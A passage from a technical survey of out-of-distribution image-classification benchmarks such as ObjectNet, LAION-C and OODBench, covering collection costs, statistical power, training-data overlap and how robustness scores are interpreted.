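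Kisel and colleagues then used 31,250 images from 625 classes to compare open answers with choices from the full list. For open answers, a program converted the model's words to a vector and picked the class name with the nearest vector. When given the list, models sometimes answered with a name that wasn't on it, which LLaVA-OneVision did for 26.8% of images. Strict scoring counts those answers as wrong, while a third method maps them to the nearest class name. The table shows accuracy on the original labels, as percentages.

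| Model | Open answer | Full list, strict | Full list, with mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0 | 43.4 | 52.7 |
| InternVL3.5 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7 | 63.9 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4o | 70.9 | 75.4 | 76.4 |

LLaVA-OneVision beats InternVL3.5 by about 3 points with open answers and loses by about 21 with strict scoring, so the format can change how models rank as well as their scores. A comparison between a shifted test set and its reference set should use the same classes and format for both. Otherwise, a set with ten classes may look easy only because it has so few.

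### The main test sets by size

The table gives the number of classes and images in each method's main test sets. The image counts for NICO++ and FOCUS are approximate.

| Test set | Kind of image | Classes | Images | Images per class | Factors varied or recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | Staged photographs | 313 | 50,000 | 160 | Background, rotation, viewpoint |
| GeoDE | Commissioned photographs | 40 | 61,940 | 1,549 | World region |
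| Dollar Street | Commissioned photographs | 289 | 38,479 | 133 | Country, household income |
| NICO++ | Curated photographs | 80 | 232,400 | 2,905 | Ten shared settings and ten more per class |
| FOCUS | Curated photographs | 10 | 21,000 | 2,100 | Weather, time of day, location |
| OOD-CV, first version | Curated photographs | 10 | 2,632 | 263 | Pose, shape, texture, context, weather |
| Li's first set | Composites | 8 | 6,400 | 800 | Background |
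| ImageNet-OOC1k, main experiment | Composites | 918 | 953,862 | 1,039 | Background, object position and size |
| PUG: Animals | Rendered images | 70 | 215,040 | 3,072 | Background, size, texture, camera angle |
| PUG: ImageNet | Rendered images | 151 | 88,328 | 585 | Background, size, texture, camera, object rotation, light |
| ImageNet-D | Generated images | 113 | 4,835 | 43 | Background, texture, material |
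| Spawrious | Generated images | 4 | 152,064 | 38,016 | Background |
| CNS-Bench | Generated images | 100 | 192,168 | 1,922 | 14 kinds of change, each at several strengths |

Image counts can mislead because some methods reuse the same objects across images, such as the single elephant in PUG: Animals or Li's 800 cut-outs. GeoDE's workers could submit up to three photographs per task, each of a different object, so its 1,549 images per class include many more individual objects.

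### What an image costs

Barbu and colleagues estimate that each object took a worker about 1.5 minutes, at an average of $10 an hour. That is $0.25 per photograph, or about $24,000 for all 95,824. Only 50,000 passed inspection, so each image kept cost $0.48. The cost rises to $1.29 per image if we count only the 18,574 that an ImageNet classifier can be tested on.

These figures leave out Mechanical Turk's fees, the years spent on the design and the app, and the manual inspection of every photograph. If an inspector took 20 seconds per photograph at the same wage, inspection would add about $5,300, or 11 cents per image kept.

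GeoDE cost $1.08 per image, or about $67,000 in total, including quality checks but not the researchers' time. Ramaswamy and colleagues say this cost limited the dataset's size, and *DataS^3* (2025), which reuses GeoDE's photographs, makes the same point about crowdsourced photographs in general. GeoDE's instructions were simpler than ObjectNet's. They asked for a well-lit, unobstructed object filling at least a quarter of the picture, and assigned no room or pose. The higher price probably reflects the quality checks and the work of recruiting more than 4,500 workers spread evenly over six regions.

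Dollar Street has no published cost per image. Photographers spent up to a day in each home. Some were volunteers, and the others received the market rate for their country. The families received no money. The dataset has about 95 photographs per home, so at a hypothetical rate of $100 a day, a photographer would cost roughly $1 per image before travel.

Existing photographs can be expensive to sort. OOD-CV's annotators spent more than 650 hours on 2,632 images. At the wage ObjectNet paid, that would cost about $2.50 per image, five times the cost of an ObjectNet photograph that passed inspection. NICO++ needed only quick judgements, two for each of more than a million images, or almost nine per image kept. If a judgement takes three seconds, the cost at the same wage would be about 7 cents per image kept.

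Rendering is far cheaper per image. *PUG* reports a rendering time of about one second per image on a V100 graphics processor. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, PUG: Animals would cost about $190 to render, or less than a tenth of a cent per image. The researchers also bought some of the 3D models and had to build the scenes, and that expense and work grow with the number of classes and backgrounds. Composites also take work to set up, but can then be produced in large numbers. Bersch and colleagues had to supervise the inpainting of 1,137 backgrounds, which can be combined with their 12,321 cut-outs in about 14 million ways.

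For generated images, filtering limits the size of a test set more than the price of each image, which changes quickly with hardware. If making and checking an image costs c and a share k passes, each image kept costs c / k. CNS-Bench kept 46% of its images, about the same share as ObjectNet. ImageNet-D kept at most 4.2% of its images with varied backgrounds, so it had to generate an average of at least about 24 for each one it kept. Checking for label errors adds to the cost because a person has to do it.

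Cheap methods make it easy to add images of the same objects, but every staged photograph is expensive. A builder with a fixed budget therefore has to choose which images to add.

### Six hundred cells and 160 photographs

If the 160 or so photographs of an ObjectNet class fall at random into its 600 cells, about 460 cells will be empty, 122 will have one photograph and 18 will have more. Measured accuracy in a cell with one photograph is either 0% or 100%, which is a very poor estimate of a model's real accuracy there.

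Averages are much easier to estimate. The 113 classes shared with ImageNet have about 4,640 photographs in each room. For ResNet-152, which scored 29%, the difference between two rooms has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.29 × 0.71 / 4,640) ≈ 0.009,

or 0.9 points. We could even average each of the 600 cells over all the classes. That would give about 31 photographs per cell and a standard error of 8 points, enough to notice a combination that models almost never get right. But it wouldn't show which objects caused the trouble.

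Measuring how two factors interact also takes more data than measuring the effect of one. Suppose we want to know whether a view from above reduces accuracy more in a bathroom than in a kitchen. We measure the effect of the viewpoint in each room, then subtract one from the other. With n photographs in each of the four cells and accuracy near p, the average effect of viewpoint has variance p(1 − p) / n, while the difference between the two effects has variance 4p(1 − p) / n. The standard error of the difference is twice as large, so detecting it takes four times as many photographs as detecting an average effect of the same size.

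Curated photographs run out sooner because a benchmark builder can't request more pictures of a rare scene. Under their first definition, Madras and Zemel found 1,539 hard positives for cars but only 55 for kites, or 12% of the test pictures with kites. At that rate, a builder would need about 12,600 photographs of kites to get as many hard positives as cars have.

### How many images are enough?

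The answer depends on the size of the difference that the builder wants to detect. Statisticians usually ask for 80% power, which means that a real difference of the chosen size would be detected four times out of five. They usually also allow a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. If two conditions use separate photographs and accuracy is near p, each condition needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / δ²

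images, where δ is the difference, 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the power. For a difference of 5 points from an accuracy of 50%, this gives

n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,570.

ObjectNet has about 40 photographs per class in each room, so an analyst could reliably detect a difference between two rooms for a single class only if it were at least about 31 points. With NICO++'s 200 images per class and setting, the minimum is 14 points. To detect a 5-point difference between rooms for each class, ObjectNet would need 1,570 photographs of each of its 313 classes in each of 4 rooms, or almost 2 million in total. At $0.48 each, they would cost about $940,000.

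Using the same object in both conditions requires far fewer. If a model is right about a mug on both backgrounds, or wrong on both, that mug tells us nothing about the difference. Only the objects whose result changes matter. Suppose 10% of objects change from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Accuracy then falls by 5 points, and 15% of the answers change. If d is the share that changes, the number of pairs needed is roughly

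n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ² = 7.84 × 0.15 / 0.0025 ≈ 470.

That is 940 images, compared with 3,140 for two separate groups. How many images pairing saves depends on d. If 40% of answers changed, the builder would need about 1,250 pairs. If the two answers in a pair were unrelated and accuracy were 50%, half of the answers would change, and the formula would again give 1,570, this time in pairs. So pairing helps most when the change in background is the only thing that could alter the answer. Such pairs are easy to make with composites and renders. For staged photographs, a worker would have to carry the same mug from the kitchen to the bedroom, which would take longer than taking one photograph but probably less time than taking three.

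Repeated pictures of the same object don't help as much with overall accuracy. If each object appears in m pictures and the results for two pictures of one object have correlation ρ, then N pictures are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Each of Li's 800 cut-outs appears on eight backgrounds. With an assumed correlation of 0.5, the 6,400 composites would be worth about 1,420 pictures of different objects. Li allowed for this by resampling the original photographs 2,000 times, instead of treating the composites as independent. Each resample drew new sets of cut-outs and background crops, and a composite counted more heavily if both its parts were drawn several times.

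Ramaswamy and colleagues used a similar idea to check whether regional differences could be due to chance. For each object, they randomly divided the images into six groups, 500 times, and recorded how much accuracy differed between the groups. For 31 of the 40 objects, the highest or lowest accuracy among the real regions fell outside the range that covered 95% of the random results. Chance alone would produce at most about four such objects. After a stricter correction for testing 40 objects, 21 remained.

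A builder who wants an average effect for household objects in general should usually choose more classes over more images per class. Suppose the effect of a background varies between classes with a standard deviation of τ, and there are K classes with n images in each of two conditions. If the classes are a fair sample, the variance of the average effect is

τ² / K + 2p(1 − p) / (Kn).

More images per class reduce only the second term. With τ at 10 points and accuracy near 50%, ten classes with 1,000 images each per condition give a standard error of 3.2 points, while a hundred classes with 100 images each give 1.2 points for the same total number of images. In practice, effects vary widely between classes. Airplanes and trucks accounted for about 70% of the accuracy lost on Li's hardest pairing, so a different choice of eight objects could have given a very different average. Fewer classes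 with more images each make sense for someone who cares about particular objects, such as the animals at one camera trap.

### Covering pairs without covering every combination

A benchmark builder can often test every pair of factor values without testing every full combination. For example, three rooms, three viewpoints and three rotations make 27 combinations, but nine suitably chosen photographs can cover every pairing of room and viewpoint, room and rotation, and viewpoint and rotation.

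| Room | From above | At 45 degrees | From the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Upright | On its side | Upside down |
| Bedroom | On its side | Upside down | Upright |
| Bathroom | Upside down | Upright | On its side |

Each rotation appears once in every row and every column, an arrangement called a Latin square. Each room therefore has the same number of upside-down objects, so we can compare average accuracy across the three rooms fairly.

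The drawback is that the combined effect of two factors can look like an effect of the third. Suppose a model scores 90% everywhere except in bathrooms seen from above, where it scores 60%. The only such cell in the table has the object upside down. The average for upside-down objects is therefore 80%, compared with 90% for the other rotations, even though rotation has no effect. With all 27 cells, the three rotations would have the same average. This is a concern because in OOD-CV, unusual context and pose together lowered accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects.

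The same approach would work for ObjectNet, and spreading the combinations over classes would reduce this problem. There are 50 × 4 = 200 pairs of rotation and room, so no design that covers all pairs can use fewer than 200 photographs per class. Number the rotations r from 0 to 49 and the rooms b from 0 to 3, then give each pair the viewpoint

v = (r + b) mod 3,

the remainder after dividing r + b by 3. Every rotation then appears with all three viewpoints, and so does every room. For the next class, the builder adds 1 before dividing, and for the one after that, 2. Any three successive classes cover all 600 cells between them.

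This design would take 62,600 photographs for 313 classes, compared with 187,800 for one photograph of every class in every cell. At $0.48 each, the photographs would cost about $30,000, only $6,000 more than the estimate for ObjectNet. Each cell would have about 104 photographs across classes, for a standard error of about 5 points at an accuracy of 50%. A single class would still have only one photograph for each pair of rotation and room, so the design wouldn't show how models handle upside-down teapots in kitchens. The app would also have to offer a cell again whenever an inspector rejected its photograph, and the cells that people find awkward would take the most attempts.

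A rendered test set can feasibly cover every pair of factor values, even when rendering every full combination would take too long. At one second per picture, rendering every combination of factors for all 724 models in PUG: ImageNet would take 64 graphics processors more than three years. Covering all pairs requires at least 64 × 18 = 1,152 pictures per model, the number of backgrounds times the number of camera orientations. Even if a practical design needed twice as many, the same processors could render it in under eight hours. Rendering time can also limit smaller projects. Leclerc and colleagues had 408 backgrounds but, for computational reasons, used only 20 when they tested all 16 of their objects.

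Li's composites cover pairs of labels in a similar way, using only 1% of the 640,000 possible combinations of cut-outs and background crops. Li matched cut-outs and crops at random within each pair of labels, so that every crop also appears once behind each kind of object.

When one factor forms a scale, a builder can instead sample evenly along it. For their most detailed analysis of ViT-B/16, Bersch and colleagues divided the distance between object and background into 20 ranges and drew 75,000 composites evenly across them. This sample covers only about half a percent of the possible combinations, but each range gets roughly 3,750 composites, enough to measure accuracy to within about 2 percentage points. The composites share objects and backgrounds, so the true margin of error is somewhat wider.

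## Do these test sets still differ from what models trained on the web have seen?

A photograph is out of distribution only relative to a particular training set. Suppose one web image in a million shows a chair lying on its side. A random sample of 1.2 million images, the size of ImageNet's training set, would contain about one such picture, while a sample of 400 million would contain about 400. A model trained on the smaller sample would have seen almost nothing like a test photograph of such a chair, while one trained on the larger would have seen hundreds of examples.

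Web training sets are too large to inspect by eye, so researchers convert images to vectors and search for training images whose vectors lie close to those of a test image. This finds copies and close lookalikes, but it is much less useful for counting how many chairs in the collection are lying on their sides, which is what matters for ObjectNet. Developers also often keep their training data private, so outsiders can't search it. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) points out that OpenAI has not released CLIP's full training set. Most experiments therefore train new versions of CLIP on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images.

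### ObjectNet scores since 2019

In 2019, ResNet-152 recognised 29% of ObjectNet's objects, and all six models in the original test scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The first two rows of the table below come from *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023). The last row gives the scores reported with ImageNet-D. All scores in the table are top-1 accuracy percentages.

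| Model | Training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 77.2 | 36.6 | 40.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Captioned web images | 63.4 | 44.1 | 19.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Captioned web images | 74.6 | 66.9 | 7.7 |

The smaller CLIP model is 14 points worse than ResNet-101 on ImageNet but 7.5 points better on ObjectNet. The larger CLIP model closes most of the original gap.

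Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. ResNet-101 is a smaller version of ResNet-152, yet its ObjectNet score here is nearly 8 points higher than ResNet-152's in 2019. The difference could come from training, cropping or the list of allowed answers. A gain of a few points from one paper to the next may therefore not reflect any real improvement.

*When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) reports scores of up to 91.3 on ObjectNet for vision-language models after further training. The model with that score also gets 95.8 on ImageNet, well above the top-1 accuracy of the strongest models in other tests, so these are probably not top-1 accuracies. The gap between its two scores is still informative. It is under 5 points, while in 2019 the gap was at least 40 points even for top-5 accuracy. Scores this close to 100 leave less room for a gap, but that can't explain most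 of the change.

In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran, Garjani and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models that answer in words, such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on established datasets, including ImageNet and its variants. None came close to the best specialised models on any task.

### More varied images or a better way of learning?

CLIP's higher ObjectNet score has several possible causes, because CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in more than one way. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five of them: the number of training images, the kind of training images, learning from captions, using text to name the classes at test time, and the contrastive loss. This loss rewards a model for giving an image a vector similar to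 that of its own caption and different from those of other images' captions.

To isolate the effect of captions, the researchers needed images with both captions and class labels. Many of ImageNet's photographs came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of its training images. They then trained the same kind of image network on these photographs twice, once with the text and once with the class labels. Both networks followed the usual relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted test sets. If captions made a model more robust, the network trained on text should have done better on the shifted sets than its ImageNet accuracy would predict.

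Those networks were weak, because half a million images is very few for learning from captions. The best version scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 9.1% on ObjectNet. A benefit might appear only in stronger models, but a second experiment, with 15 million captioned Flickr images, supported the same conclusion. Fang and colleagues first trained a network on the images alone. They then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes, used the matches as labels, and threw the captions away. The resulting classifier performed about as well as one trained like CLIP on the same images.

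The number of images doesn't explain the difference either. When earlier researchers trained models on smaller random samples of a training set, accuracy fell, but the relationship between scores on ordinary and shifted test sets stayed the same. The remaining explanation is the kind of images, and Fang and colleagues conclude that the greater variety of web images is the main cause of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers use varied images that nobody has sorted into classes.

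Better learning can still raise a model's score on these test sets. CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 23 points higher than CLIP ViT-B/32 on ObjectNet and 11 points higher on ImageNet, although OpenAI trained both on the same kind of web data. The conclusion about variety applies to how models with the same ImageNet accuracy compare on a shifted test set. A larger network can raise both scores without changing the relationship between them.

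### Copies of the test photographs

A varied training set could include copies of the test images. OpenAI's researchers checked for this when they introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Across 35 datasets, the median share of test images that also appeared in the training data was 2.2%, and the highest was 21.5%. ObjectNet had no overlap because its photographs were newer than CLIP's training data. Models trained on data gathered later could have seen those photographs.

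They also compared accuracy on the overlapping images with accuracy on the rest, but this comparison is unreliable because the two groups can differ in difficulty. On one video dataset, accuracy appeared to be 20% lower on the overlapping examples, which can't be explained by the model having seen them in training. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* makes the same criticism and suggests that overlap explains CLIP's good results on natural shifts. Its evidence is that a public subset of the training data contains images similar to those in the test sets. This shows that CLIP could have benefited from those images, but not that it would do worse without them.

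Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested that by retraining models. They first searched LAION-400M for near-copies of test images and found them for 1,553 of the 50,889 black-and-white sketches in ImageNet-Sketch, but for none of the 18,574 ObjectNet photographs that show ImageNet's classes.

They then removed lookalikes as well as copies. For each test image t, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, and deleted every web image x for which

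s(t, x) > max s(t, x′), taken over all ImageNet training images x′,

where s is the similarity between two images' vectors. After this step, no web image was closer to a test image than ImageNet's own closest image. They started from 200 million web images, the number left after removing near-duplicates within LAION-400M, and added ImageNet's training images so that both collections had the same closest match.

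| Test set | Web images removed | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 72.9 | 69.5 |
| ObjectNet | 0.3 million | 44.0 | 43.7 |

For ObjectNet, the removal made almost no difference. In another version of the experiment, without ImageNet's images, the ObjectNet score fell from 44.8% to 42.8%. But it fell just as far when the researchers instead removed lookalikes of the sketches, so the drop probably has little to do with images that resemble ObjectNet's. Copies and close lookalikes are therefore not the main reason for CLIP's score, at least for models trained on LAION.

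LAION has many more moderately similar images than ImageNet. After the removal, about 1.56 million of its images were at least 90% as similar to an ObjectNet photograph as that photograph's closest match in ImageNet, compared with about 52,000 in ImageNet's training set. This fits the explanation based on variety, but the similarity measure came from a CLIP model, whose vectors may mostly reflect which object is in the picture. If so, an upright chair and an upside-down one could count as similar, and the search would miss the differences that ObjectNet was meant to test.

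### Removing a whole visual style

CLIP trained without lookalikes of the test sketches still scored a surprisingly high 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch. According to Mayilvahanan and colleagues, an ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%. But other sketches remained in CLIP's training data. A model that has seen thousands of drawings of cats may learn how drawings depict things in general, then use that to recognise a drawing of a dog.

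In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to remove every drawing, painting and graphic. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. An image counted as natural if it kept fine texture, as photographs do, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. They used most of these labels to train classifiers to sort the other images, with cut-offs strict enough that about 98% of the images assigned to a group belonged there. This produced 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also found that at least 6.4% of the training images in the 2023 experiment, or about 12 million, were still renditions.

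The researchers trained the same small version of CLIP on different mixtures of 57 million images. They removed images of the wrong style from every test set, including ObjectNet, which was one of the test sets of photographs.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

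When CLIP was trained without renditions, its accuracy on them fell by more than half. Much of its apparent ability to handle an unfamiliar style therefore came from having seen that style in training. The true drop could be slightly larger, because a collection of 57 million images that is 98% pure still contains about a million that don't belong.

Accuracy on photographs didn't fall, as expected with 57 million photographs still in the training set. The experiment therefore can't show whether ObjectNet's odd rooms and poses are familiar to CLIP in the way that drawings are. Testing that would require retraining without certain photographs, such as all those of chairs that aren't upright. A program that estimates an object's pose could find most of these photographs. An "unusual room" would be harder to define, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect some shifts to be difficult to describe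 precisely enough for a classifier.

### LAION-C replaces blur with stranger distortions

ImageNet-C has a similar problem. Its noise, blur, simulated weather and digital damage, such as pixelation, were a sensible test for models trained on ImageNet's mostly clean pictures. But the web has many blurred, grainy and heavily compressed images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found LAION images resembling each of ImageNet-C's four groups of damage. Even before web-scale training, some methods for making models more robust worked mainly because they trained the models on distortions like those in the test.

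LAION-C uses six distortions that its designers expected to be rare even on the web. They applied each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs, giving 131,040 images. To make the task practical for people, they grouped ImageNet's classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and tool, so random guessing is correct about 6% of the time. They set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a standard vision transformer could do no better than guess.

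The table gives accuracy averaged over all five strengths, as percentages. The best model is a different one for different distortions.

| Distortion | What happens to the photograph | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Other photographs of similar colour replace its tiles | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Glitched | Regions slide sideways and the colours separate | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
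| Vertical lines | Short, bent strokes replace the detail | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Alternate squares become lighter and darker | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 150 to 1,000 shapes cover it | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 100 to 1,200 patches of other photographs cover it | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |

The best model overall, a large image classifier called EVA, averaged 67.5%. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, while a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. The best human participants averaged 55.2%.

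The human figures come from 19 students in a darkened room, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each student judged 600 pictures, 300 for each of two distortions, so about six people saw any one distortion. With 300 pictures and an accuracy near 55%, one person's score has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The best person and the best model scored too closely on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines to rank them. On the other three distortions, the models' lead is far too large to be chance, though people might have done better with more time.

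Models may have gained part of that lead from context. At the highest intensity, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li, Klein and colleagues suggest that models use whatever background is still visible. The background can help because LAION-C applies its unfamiliar distortions to ImageNet's ordinary scenes, where a boat is usually on water. Covering ObjectNet's photographs with the same stickers would show how much of the models' advantage depends on context.

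The errors also suggest that people and models use different information. The researchers measured how often a person and a model were both right or both wrong on the same image, and compared this with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_observed − p_chance) / (1 − p_chance)

Two observers who are each right 60% of the time would agree on 52% of images by chance. If they agreed on 70%, κ would be 0.18 / 0.48, or about 0.38. The values for people and models were mostly between 0 and 0.4. A value of 1 would mean that they fail on exactly the same images.

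Li, Klein and colleagues offer two measurements of how new LAION-C's distortions are. First, models do worse on LAION-C than on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C. This is weak evidence, because an object that is mostly covered is hard to recognise even when the covering is familiar. Second, a standard distance between the vectors of two image collections is about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. This is better evidence of a difference, but it compares whole collections and can't show that LAION has no similar pictures. It probably has some, since photo mosaics and glitch art are established genres, and the code for the glitches was itself inspired by a public program for making them. It is therefore safer to say that the distortions are rarer than blur than to say that models have never seen them.

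In a further experiment, the researchers trained a large model on 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, and changed little on clean images. The distorted pictures therefore still contain enough information to recognise most objects. If web data gave models even part of this exposure to blur and noise, their high scores on ImageNet-C would be weak evidence of how well they handle distortions that are new to them.

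### OODBench lets other models decide what is unfamiliar

Since the training data of most vision-language models is private, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, used other models to judge what is unfamiliar. They took labelled photographs from COCO, another general collection called LVIS, and two collections of street scenes for self-driving cars. Two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, then scored how well each picture x matched each label c. A model marked the pair as out of distribution if the score S(x, c) was below 0.05 or if

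S(x, c) − max S(x, c′) < 0, taken over all other labels c′,

which means that some other label matched the picture better. The benchmark has about 40,000 questions. In 18,000 of them, both models had marked the pair, and in 22,000 only one had. The tested models had to answer yes or no to whether the picture contained the object, and also to whether it did not, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary pairs (%) | Marked by one model (%) | Marked by both (%) |
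|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 |
| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4 | 64.7 | 68.7 |

Lin and colleagues report that most models lose 20 to 30 points on the pairs that both models marked. They also write that every model does worst on these pairs, but Qwen2.5-VL did better on them than on pairs that only one model marked.

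The second rule makes the benchmark mainly a test of whether models notice secondary objects. If a street photograph contains a car, a person, a traffic light and a handbag, only one of these labels can match best, so the rule marks the other three as out of distribution, even if the street is ordinary. Lin and colleagues intend this to some extent, since their definition includes objects that are not closely related to the main subject of a picture. But such objects are also likely to be small or partly hidden, and these models are often trained on COCO. The 20-to-30-point loss is therefore good evidence that models overlook secondary objects, but weak evidence about scenes unlike those in their training data.

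As with ImageNet-D, some of the accuracy loss comes from selecting pairs that are difficult for particular models, here CLIP and BLIP-2. The choice of selecting models doesn't seem to matter much. When the researchers replaced both with two others and used only COCO photographs, GPT-4o's accuracy on the marked pairs changed from 73.7% to 75.9%. But all four selecting models learned by matching images with text, so they may share weaknesses.

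The wording of the question mattered more. Asking Gemini to work step by step raised its accuracy on the pairs marked by both models from 63.5% to 73.5%, so it could evidently recognise some of the objects it had missed. The same instruction lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary pairs from 92.0% to 78.1%.

Newer models still lose accuracy on unfamiliar versions of other visual tasks. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports results on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, such as jigsaws, point counting and folding. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell from 92.6% on the ordinary puzzles to 80.6% on the out-of-distribution ones, Gemini 4 Argon's from 87.6% to 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5's from 71.3% to 48.7%. These puzzles don't test object recognition, so the results don't show how the same models would do on ObjectNet.

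### Keeping test images out of training data

Barbu and colleagues anticipated some of these problems when they built ObjectNet. They banned training on its images and gave each one a red border one pixel wide, which testers must remove before running a model. The border was meant to let people search for the images online and check whether any training set contained them. The team was partly responding to an earlier leak, in which a popular set of bird photographs turned out to overlap with ImageNet.

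The border takes little effort to add and gives careful developers an easy way to filter out the photographs. But it only helps if somebody looks for it before the images are processed. Shrinking a photograph from 2,000 pixels across to 224 reduces the border to about a tenth of a pixel, and cropping removes it. Outsiders also can't search a private training set. The ban covers training but not choosing between models, so a developer could try 50 versions of a model and release the one with the best ObjectNet score without breaking it.

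New photographs, such as those taken for Common-O Bench, can't appear in data gathered before they existed, but later models may train on them once they are online. Even the older data can contain similar images, which seem to matter more than copies for ObjectNet.

Keeping a test set private protects it for longer but makes it less convenient to use, which is why most ImageNet results come from the public validation images. If a company offers its model only through its own servers, testers also have to send the company the test images.

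A compromise is to divide the photographs at random, publish half and keep the other half private. The two halves are equally difficult on average, so a model that does clearly better on the public half has probably benefited from its publication. For the 18,574 ObjectNet photographs in classes shared with ImageNet, and an accuracy near 90%, the difference between the halves would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so a 1.5-point advantage from publication would usually be detectable.

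Builders could also collect a new set every few years, but ImageNetV2 showed how easily a repeated procedure changes the difficulty of the images. An old model can help correct for this if its developers gathered its training data before either set existed. Suppose the old model scores 70% on the old set and 66% on the new one, while a recent model scores 85% and 78%. The old model's score drops by 4 points, so about 3 of the 7 points the recent model loses may come from its exposure to the old set. This estimate assumes that the new photographs are harder by the same amount for both models. If they show new products that only the recent model has seen, the added difficulty is probably greater for the old model, and exposure would account for more than 3 points.

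## How should a score on a shifted test set be read?

A score of 65% on a shifted test set could be good or poor, depending on how hard the images are and how well similar models do on them. Researchers use several measures to interpret such scores, and these can rank the same models differently.

### Accuracy, drop and the worst group

Raw accuracy on the shifted set is the simplest measure. It estimates how often a model will be right, provided the test photographs resemble the ones the model will see in use. But it doesn't show whether a high score comes from the model handling the shift well or from the model being better at recognition in general.

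The drop (reference accuracy minus shifted accuracy) is meant to isolate the effect of the shift, but it can be badly misleading. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and compared versions of ResNet-50 on it. The table shows three of the paper's error rates, converted to percentage accuracies. Adversarial training uses images altered slightly to fool the network. DeepAugment and AugMix distort the training images in varied ways.

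| Training | ImageNet, same 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1 | 36.1 | 56.0 |
| Adversarial | 74.9 | 31.4 | 43.5 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 92.0 | 46.8 | 45.2 |

Adversarial training has the smallest drop in accuracy between ordinary photographs and ImageNet-R, but also the lowest accuracy on ImageNet-R. The drop is small because adversarial training reduced accuracy on both sets, and reduced it more on ordinary photographs. Random guessing would have no drop, so a small drop alone doesn't show that a network is robust.

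Accuracy can also drop sharply even when the images contain nothing new. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) scores how strongly each image resembles classes other than its own, for example because a sea background suggests "ship". The shifted sets it analyzed contained more of these confusable images than the reference set, and this difference accounted for much of the lost accuracy.

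Worst-group accuracy can reveal a failure that an average hides, such as poor results on waterbirds over land. But the lowest of several noisy scores tends to fall below the true worst-group accuracy. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of six regions, and the test set has 100 images from each. Each region's score has a standard error of 4 points, and the lowest of the six will average about 75%. With more groups or fewer images per group, it would be lower, so worst-group accuracies are comparable only between models tested on the same groups.

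### Effective robustness

Raw accuracy on a shifted test set can rank models in an unhelpful order. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one model falls from 80% to 75% on the shifted set and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model has slightly higher shifted accuracy, but we would expect a much larger lead from a model that is 10 points better on ordinary images.

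Effective robustness makes that expectation explicit. The analyst plots reference accuracy against shifted accuracy for many ordinary models and fits a line. If acc₁ and acc₂ are a model's reference and shifted accuracies, and β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts, then

effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁).

If the line predicts 60% and the model scores 65%, its effective robustness is 5 points.

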